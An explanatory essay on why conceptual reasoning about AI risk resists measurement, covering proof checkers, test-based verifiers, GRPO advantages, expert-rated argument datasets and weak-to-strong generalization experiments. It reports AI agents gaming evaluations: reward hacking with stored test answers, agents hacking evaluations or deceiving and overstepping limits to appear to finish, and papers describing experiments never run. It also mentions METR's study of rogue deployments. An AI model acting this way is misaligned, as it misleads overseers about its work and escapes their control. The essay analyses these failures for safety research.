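# Why conceptual reasoning about AI risk is harder to measure than math and coding

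## What is conceptual reasoning about AI risk?

Conceptual reasoning deals with questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for reaching one. People make progress on these questions by weighing arguments. Philosophy is the familiar example. Research on the risks of advanced AI is another, because many of its questions concern systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers ask whether an AI far more capable than today's would pursue aims its developers never intended, whether anyone would notice in time, and which of today's safety measures would still work on it.

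Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual, roughly, if it meets two conditions. First, nobody can realistically access the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which one could score a response, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving the question. Second, people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. For example, nobody can find out how many birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died, but that question isn't conceptual, because debate wouldn't bring anyone closer to the answer.

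The definition does not depend on how difficult a question is. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, as an example of a non-conceptual question. The hypothesis was still open then, but mathematicians agreed on what would settle it, and a proof settled it fourteen months later.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended.) He counts research as conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without getting to see the answer afterwards, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could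 test its predictions and check its mathematics.

### Three questions side by side

| | Is this proof valid? | Does this patch pass its tests? | Does this result on a current model tell us anything about a far more capable one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What would count as a correct answer** | Every step follows from the axioms | Every test in a fixed set passes | How the later model behaves when it could do real harm |
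| **Who could check it** | Anyone with a proof checker and enough memory | Anyone who can run the tests | Nobody beforehand; experts can only weigh arguments |
| **How fast** | Minutes, even for millions of lines | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to rate one short argument; no set time for a verdict |
| **At what cost** | Computer time | Computer time, once someone has written the tests | Expert time; the direct experiment could cause the harm itself |

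Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit enough for a program to check. Such a program is a *verifier*, which determines whether an output is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, with about 50 GB of memory. Another checker, with independently written code, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of Lean users had compiled the code themselves. More ordinary mathematics can be checked even faster. Leonardo de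 Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker gets through Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

A patch is a change to an existing program, often one that fixes a bug. To grade it, a computer applies the change and runs a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching example of such a verifier in about twenty lines of code. It runs the tests with a three-second limit and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time out. Grading takes longer on real projects. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 attempts by coding agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it added only 41 to 180 seconds, depending on which of three scoring methods the researchers used.

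Suppose researchers find a training method that stops a current model from lying in tests. They want to know how a far more capable model trained this way would behave when it has a real chance to do harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put a model in that situation and watch. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to have some flaw. They must then judge how relevant the results are, since no program does this for them.

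A correct answer exists here, in a sense, because the more capable model will behave one way or another. Carlsmith makes the same point about forecasts of the far future, where the facts will eventually be known, but not when someone has to evaluate the forecast. This is why the definition includes the word *accessible*.

People can still assess the arguments. Raters in Cooper and colleagues' project took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one objection to one short text. In that time, the fastest proof checker could have gone through the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis at least once and established whether it was valid. A rating gives only the rater's opinion of one argument among many.

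### Most real questions are mixed

Most important questions are only partly conceptual. Cooper and colleagues give the example of designing a voting rule, which might begin with a list of axioms, or properties the rule should have. Whether the axioms contradict one another is a mathematical question that a proof can settle, but whether they capture what people mean by a fair election is a conceptual question.

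A single paragraph can contain both kinds of question. Under approval voting, each voter may vote for as many candidates as she likes. One argument in the dataset concerns a voter, Alice, who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. It follows from the set-up that if she is confident C will lose but fears B might beat A, she should vote for A alone. But people have to argue about whether that vote is not fully honest, and whether a voting rule is worse for encouraging it.

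Even in machine-checked mathematics, people must judge whether a formal statement means what they intended, because a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The formal statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero gives a counterexample. An expert would spot that quickly, but other statements take much more work to check. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of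 them. The post also looks at 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

This resembles one of the conceptual questions that Cooper and colleagues list, which is whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept. Experts who examine this in mathematics will mostly agree, but there is much less reason to expect agreement about a concept like "fairness", or "deception" in an AI system.

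Code has the same split, since tests can settle whether a patch passes them but its quality is partly a matter of judgement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. That noise was considerable, as they approved only 68% of the human-written patches they were shown, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR does not read the result as a limit on what the models could do, since a human developer would normally get feedback and try again. But passing the tests is a different standard from being good enough to use, and only the first has a verifier.

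The question about far more capable models has checkable parts too. A colleague can rerun the experiment, look for bugs and redo the statistics. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks like these *crisp*, because success can be verified and experts reliably agree on it. *Fuzzy* tasks lack clear criteria for success. People can still judge some of them well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is the case for drawing conclusions about advanced AI from stand-in experiments. They also warn that work that looks crisp can contain hidden judgement calls. A researcher who sets an AI to search for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look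 for and how to interpret a given episode, and those decisions affect the larger conclusion.

### Conclusions, arguments and the ability to argue

A test of conceptual reasoning could measure whether a conclusion is right, whether an argument for or against it is good, or whether a model can produce good arguments of its own. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others, because people often reach true conclusions through bad arguments, and a reasonable argument can favour a false conclusion.

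The answer to a conceptual question, by definition, can't be checked, so Cooper and colleagues grade arguments instead. Their example is utilitarianism, usually understood as the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If Alice proposes it, Bob might object that it conflicts with strong moral intuitions, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Even without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, one can see that the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only talking about finite cases. The objection about intuitions is weak if she has already addressed it and Bob only restates it.

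Carlsmith partly agrees. He writes that philosophers often agree reasonably well on which work is of top quality, but much less on the answers. He still counts the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

This approach also leaves open whether good arguments lead to true conclusions. Cooper and colleagues assume that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions, on the grounds that people typically reach philosophical views through arguments. That is true, but it doesn't show how often those views are right.

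Producing arguments is a separate skill from judging them. A person can recognise a devastating objection when someone else makes it, without having thought of it themselves. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes a way to test the ability to produce arguments, in which one model writes a new objection to a text and another grades it, using already graded objections to the same text as a guide. So far, the index's scores include only the ability to judge arguments.

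### Benchmarks, rubrics and AI judges

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the patches in METR's study, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a computer then runs some tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. The score is the share of problems solved. Even here, the answer key is imperfect. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, and OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict because their writers wanted to check one specific change, not every possible solution.

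The answer key for conceptual questions has to come from people. Each item in Cooper and colleagues' dataset pairs a *position*, a text that makes a claim or argument, with a *critique*, a text that argues against it. Experts rate the critique, and a model scores well if its ratings resemble theirs. The score therefore measures agreement with particular experts, so it is informative only to the extent that they judge well.

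To keep their ratings comparable, the raters follow a *rubric*, a written guide to what to score and what each score means. Two of its seven scores matter most. *Centrality* is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the critique succeeds against those claims. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, so 0.25 means about a quarter. In one of the rubric's examples, somebody argues that AI can remember everything and that this makes it *potentially* very dangerous. A critic replies that a perfect memory does not *necessarily* make an AI dangerous, and describes a harmless system that has one. If the critic's example is sound, the reply scores fairly high on strength but very low on centrality, because the first person never claimed that the danger was inevitable.

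An *AI judge* is a language model used as a grader. The simplest version in Cooper and colleagues' experiments needs only a page of instructions. The model receives the position, the critique and descriptions of what 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. It must think step by step and end with a number in a format that a program can read. Grading an argument this way is almost as convenient as running a test suite, but the grade is less trustworthy because the judge needs the same skill that is being measured.

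Developers can also use scores to train a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier or a judge scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A score from a verifier is called a *verifiable reward*. Training favours whatever raises the score, even when the scoring is mistaken. For example, if a judge scores confident prose too highly, the model will learn to write confident prose.

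### Why measure it at all

A skill is hard to improve if nobody can measure it. Carlsmith points out that developers can train directly on a good evaluation, or just use it to test changes and keep the ones that help. This matters for AI risk because many safety plans rely on AI systems to do part of the thinking, and Cooper and colleagues argue that much of this thinking concerns questions whose answers can't be verified in practice.

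Current models are much stronger on tasks where progress is easy to check. In a June report on the use of AI agents inside AI companies, METR (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, as in making a program run faster, the agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The same agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. The comparison is rough because stealth has little to do with conceptual reasoning, but strategic judgement is close to what the agents would need under most of these safety plans.

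## How does cheap checking help models at math and coding?

Models are strong at math and coding partly because developers can train them on tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and learns from the score of each attempt. This kind of training has driven the gains in both fields, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

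### Learning from the attempts that pass

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* starts with a problem that a program can grade, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of options. A verifier then scores each attempt. In the usual set-up, described in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an attempt earns 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

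The training procedure has to turn these scores into changes to the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula as:

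*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ*

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of attempt *i*, *μ* is the group's mean reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). The result, *Aᵢ*, is the attempt's *advantage*.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the failing ones are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root is about 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

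Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a passing attempt a wrong turn gets as much credit as the step that corrects it. Wrong turns are more common in failing attempts, which limits the damage because training over many groups makes them less likely overall.

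To keep each step small, the training objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token that had a probability of 0.10 in a passing attempt brings no further gain above 0.12. The version in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also penalizes drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

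When rewards are either 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on *p*, the share of attempts that pass. A passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and a failing one has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no fails |

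A successful attempt changes the model most when it is the only success in its group. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if all eight were wrong. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight will contain no successes 92% of the time.

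All this takes many scores, so the time needed for each one matters. One pass through a thousand problems, with eight attempts at each, requires 8,000 scores. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed 5 to 15 minutes per critique, so 8,000 ratings would take them about 670 to 2,000 hours. A verifier needs only computer time, and many copies can run at once.

The formula also shows why a less reliable score would be risky. If an AI judge replaced the verifier and graded eight equally good objections to an argument, it might by chance give seven of them 0.50 and the eighth 0.55. The eighth would then get an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct proof among eight, because dividing by the standard deviation puts small and large differences on the same scale. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant that skips the division, which would give the eighth objection an advantage of only about 0.04. Random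 errors like this mostly waste computation because they cancel out over many groups, but a consistent preference, such as one for confident prose, doesn't.

### The same check for training, testing and search

Once someone has written a verifier, developers can reuse it. For a benchmark, they keep some problems out of training, run the verifier on the model's attempts at them, and report the share that pass. They can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it try a problem many times and keeping the answers that pass.

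Making several attempts and checking each one can greatly raise a model's success rate, even though the model is no more skilled than before. If a single attempt passes 25% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. But the gain depends on being able to tell which attempts pass. A person who must hand in one of the eight and can't tell them apart still succeeds only 25% of the time.

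Many checks give more than a pass or a fail. AlgoTune, a benchmark that scores how much a model can speed up numerical programs, returns a number that can rise a little with each change. An agent can keep the changes that help, drop the others and go on for days. Tasks that allow this are called *hill-climbable*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) applies the same idea to software projects that would take a person weeks and now seem within reach of AI. These projects suit hill-climbing especially well because their specifications are so precise.

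A verifier can also grade tasks that no human can do. Epoch AI has collected math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. An AI that solves one gets full credit, even though nobody had an answer to compare it with. On a benchmark built on expert ratings, a model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

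Mathematics also has an intermediate case, in which people grade written proofs. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. No program could have checked those proofs. Epoch AI suggests the grading went smoothly because the contest had refined its practice over decades. Human graders can thus work well where a field has long agreed on what a complete answer looks like. Research on AI risk is much younger, and its researchers often disagree about what one looks like.

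When training, search and the benchmark all use the same check, a flaw in that check produces no warning. Training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, search picks out the attempts that exploit it, and the benchmark counts them as successes, so the score rises at every stage.

### What a pass leaves open

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. If three tests check a function that should sort lists, a program can pass by storing the three expected lists and returning them, without sorting anything. In the example with eight attempts, this program would get the same +1.73 as a correct one. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises the measured score without doing the task better.

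Code that wasn't written to game the tests can also pass them and still fall short. In the summer of 2025, METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks from its trial of AI tools with working developers. The agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). In a later, larger METR study, project maintainers rejected only roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the code improved.

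Proof checkers have a narrower weakness, since the formal statement they check may not be the one people meant. A model trained on a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zeros can earn full reward by disproving it with three zeros, without learning anything about Fermat's actual problem.

A proof checker saves people a great deal of work. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. To trust it, a person has to understand the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but can let the machine check the 17 million lines of Lean. Tests also save work, though less, since reading them is usually quicker than reading the whole program. A reader of an argument about AI risk has to weigh the premises, the steps and their relevance, and can't judge the whole argument by checking a short part of it.

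Agents exploit these weaknesses in practice. METR studied the most advanced models of early 2026 and found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks had succeeded because the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents routinely deceiving or overstepping their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Scores on checkable tasks can therefore be too high, which distorts any comparison with other tasks.

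### How models do where checking is costly

That work was part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. To assess the agents' capabilities, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges.

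One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, shows how far agents can get with a clear target. An agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The target is clear because the copy should do whatever the original does. Agents completed versions of this task that would take people weeks. The open-ended challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. These challenges are part of the evidence for METR's finding that agents were weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary.

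There are only eight challenges, and they differ in more than how easily someone can check them. For instance, breaking into a computer system has a fairly definite outcome, but it also requires stealth and outwitting an opponent. Whether an imitation of sunlight is good enough depends on its purpose. The weaker results could come from vague goals, adversaries or unfamiliar subject matter. This mixture of tasks probably matters more for the comparison than the companies' freedom to redact material or to leave the exercise without anyone being told.

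A November 2026 update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the question. METR is known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long people need for them, and that length has been growing exponentially. The update added longer tasks and some that rely on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

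The second result bears directly on conceptual reasoning, because Cooper and colleagues' dataset measures the skill of judging arguments. The first is striking but harder to interpret, because designing a useful evaluation is difficult for people too. The zero would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human designs that the same researchers would call useful in a blind review.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published an estimate of how fast models improve on well-specified tasks. A small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on such tasks roughly twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), compared with March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Faster growth in computing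 power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

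For conceptual reasoning, the more important limit is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. This is hard to avoid, because researchers measuring a change of pace need benchmarks they can run on many models over several years, and such benchmarks mostly test programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. A measure made of checkable tasks can't show whether progress on other tasks also sped up.

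Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They object that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks in real settings and has people study the outcome.

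*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the CRUX study, in which agents wrote papers on two open-ended research projects that people had already completed and published. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work on a conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers complained of badly motivated experiments, the lack of a new contribution and prose that was nearly impossible to follow. Survey respondents had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better.

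These reviews are good evidence that agents had trouble with open-ended research in mid-2026, but weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Measuring that would require testing agents on the same open-ended tasks at two dates, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs as models improve. It would also require a common unit, because a reviewer's score of 2 out of 6 can't be subtracted from the share of software tasks that an agent completes. METR's measure, which uses human working time, comes closest to a common unit, but it requires someone to decide when a task counts as done.

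### How much of the gap is ability?

Even a skilled model could score lower on open-ended work if the graders are unreliable. In METR's study of patches, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written code that their own projects had already accepted, so a model that wrote equally good code would have appeared to fail about a third of the time. A grading program, by contrast, normally gives the same result when it marks the same patch twice.

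Without a cheap check, a model also can't test its work as it goes. In the example above, an agent that passes 25% of the time per attempt reaches 90% if it can test eight attempts and keep one that passes. Without the verifier, its success rate falls back to 25%. That 65-point drop matters to anyone who needs the work done, even though the model is just as good at a single attempt. Some of the gap between software tasks and research papers probably has the same cause, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much.

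But models still do badly on some tasks that have a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) introduces InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had found and that the models hadn't seen. The agents could run experiments, measure the gain, and use the results to guide their next attempts. Their best efforts reached 15% of the improvement from the human method, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Difficulty with scoring can't explain this shortfall, because the improvement is easy to measure. The comparison is demanding, though. The human method was worth publishing because it worked, and many human teams looking for a new technique over the same period would have achieved a smaller improvement.

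Another result points to carelessness or dishonesty. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished direction for follow-up research and listed the conditions that a paper on it must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, which is a strict standard. But 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. It's hard to blame these failures on disagreement among graders, because whether an experiment took place is a matter of fact.

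The agents' behaviour fits how reward works. A paper that looks complete can satisfy a reader who doesn't check the records, just as a program with stored answers can pass three tests. The benchmark doesn't show what caused the behaviour, and training on weak checks is only one possible cause.

Models can also do badly on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI gave models the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture along with the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. Any grader can mark the answers in moments, and people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour, but top models scored around 40%. In OpenAI's internal figures from November 2026, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents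 ace 79% of training-run checks*). Code is usually easier to check than research, but agents did worst on the coding tasks.

Easy checking makes a skill easier to train and measure, but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Developers still have to build suitable problems, and the model has to succeed occasionally to have any successes to learn from. For open-ended research, the evidence suggests that models lack ability, in addition to their work being hard to score. The strongest evidence comes from InnovationEval and the integrity failures, since neither depends much on a grader's taste.

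### Does the skill carry over?

Some well-known forecasts depend on the answer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate for Anthropic to infer that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI researchers will probably surpass human ones in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a company without human researchers would also need AI to choose what to study and judge what the results mean.

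Some skill from math and coding almost certainly carries over to conceptual work, because conceptual work contains checkable parts. A model that has become better at logic through proofs should be better at noticing when two premises of an argument contradict each other. Skill at long software tasks also seems to help in less orderly settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first CRUX experiment, in which an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. No test suite guided it through the whole process, but the task still had a clear end, because anyone could check whether the app was in the store.

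The reviews of the two AI-written research papers suggest that a skill may not carry over to a new setting. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals. When these failed, it concluded that no such signals exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. A checker would reject a formal proof that generalized from a few cases to all cases, but nothing stopped the agent from doing so in a paper. The agent may have known that the reasoning was invalid and not applied that knowledge, or it may have learned to avoid the mistake only where something catches it.

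Evidence is mixed on whether training on checkable problems helps models judge arguments. This training teaches models to reason at length before they answer, so if that skill carried over fully, longer reasoning should also help them judge critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that in 2025 it hardly did. Newer models have scored higher on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, but developers also change the training data, model size and human feedback between releases, so the higher scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on proofs and code.

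## Why is it hard to check what an experiment says about much smarter models?

Some AI safety experiments produce scores as exact as those of any coding benchmark, but there is no built-in way to check how well results from today's models apply to far more capable ones. An experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023 is a good example. Its designers meant it as a stand-in for a problem that didn't exist yet, and they listed many of the ways it might mislead.

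Developers train their models partly on human ratings, which works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether that code was safe to run or even did what the user had asked. The researchers had no such model to study, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

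### A weak teacher and a strong student

The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers, which made it a supervisor that was useful but often wrong. The small model then labelled new examples, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels, including the errors. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, meaning how well it could do the task with perfect supervision.

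One might expect the large model to copy the small one, mistakes and all, since the training rewards exactly that. But a large model has already learned a lot about such tasks from its original training on text. The labels may only need to indicate which task the trainers want, and the model can then do it better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

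*PGR = (strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)*

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached its ceiling.

One of their smaller experiments used image recognition. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A newer model reached 63.7% when it learned from correct labels and 60.7% when it learned from AlexNet's. The PGR is therefore (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 0.58. An even better model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of about 0.42. This model was more accurate than the first with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was lower because its accuracy with correct labels was so much higher.

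The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model's original training used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest's.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the weak labels | Effect of extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of text-classification questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
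| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when training went through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, but only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The method that helped so much on text rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. It did not work on every task, and the results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task closest to how developers steer chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably work badly for superhuman models without further research.

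Once the models have made their predictions, a computer can calculate the PGR in moments. Training takes longer, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that each run takes less than two hours with small models. In that Anthropic project, AI agents optimized the PGR.

Researchers can't calculate PGR for the problem that the experiment represents, even if they have a superhuman model to test. All three numbers in the formula come from comparing answers with an answer key, and tasks that people can't evaluate would have no key.

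### From the result to the prediction

To get from the 2023 result to a claim about superhuman models, one needs three premises:

1. Supervision by a small model resembles supervision by people in the respects that matter.
2. The effect survives when models become far more capable.
3. The future model does not behave differently because it knows that people are testing it.

If all three premises hold, people could expect to draw out much of what a superhuman model knows by training it on their own imperfect judgements. Someone who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all three about a 51% chance. If one premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the experiment would no longer be a good reason to believe it. Experiments can provide evidence about each premise, but none can show whether 80% was a sensible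 number.

### Do people err the way small models do?

A model trained on human writing is good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that a superhuman model could easily imitate its human supervisors, including their mistakes. The large models in their experiment had no comparable training in predicting the small models that supervised them, so the experiment may understate how often superhuman models will copy their supervisors' mistakes.

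They tried an extreme version by adding a sentence to every question stating which answer the supervisor favoured, so that the student could copy it without effort. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence method. The supervisor was exactly as accurate as before, but the student could now predict its errors.

They also compared labels with random errors to labels whose errors the student could reproduce exactly. At the same error rate, students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly more accurate when the errors were reproducible. A later blog post with the same title, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), compares random errors to typos in a textbook. A student who can't predict the typos learns roughly what a clean copy would have taught. A false theory repeated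 in every chapter would do more damage, and human errors about advanced AI could well resemble that. One reason is that researchers share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

The other difference Burns and colleagues stress is what the student already knew. GPT-4's training text probably contained simple science questions similar to those in the test, so a few flawed labels may have been enough to bring out familiar skills. Superhuman skills may be harder to bring out, because no human text demonstrates them. The image experiment partly addressed this problem, because the newer models had never seen any labels for the pictures, but recognizing objects in photographs is still something people do well.

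The 2025 post draws the stronger conclusion from this that the method would have to work for a different reason to produce superhuman performance. The usual explanation of the effect is that the student has already seen something close to the desired behaviour. The method could work for another reason, since language models do give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before, but the 2023 results would then be weaker evidence that it does.

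Models have also changed in more than size. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a follow-up in which the strong model determines when it needs the weak labels, still used strong and weak models that differed only in size. The paper warns that future strong models may also differ in reasoning and planning.

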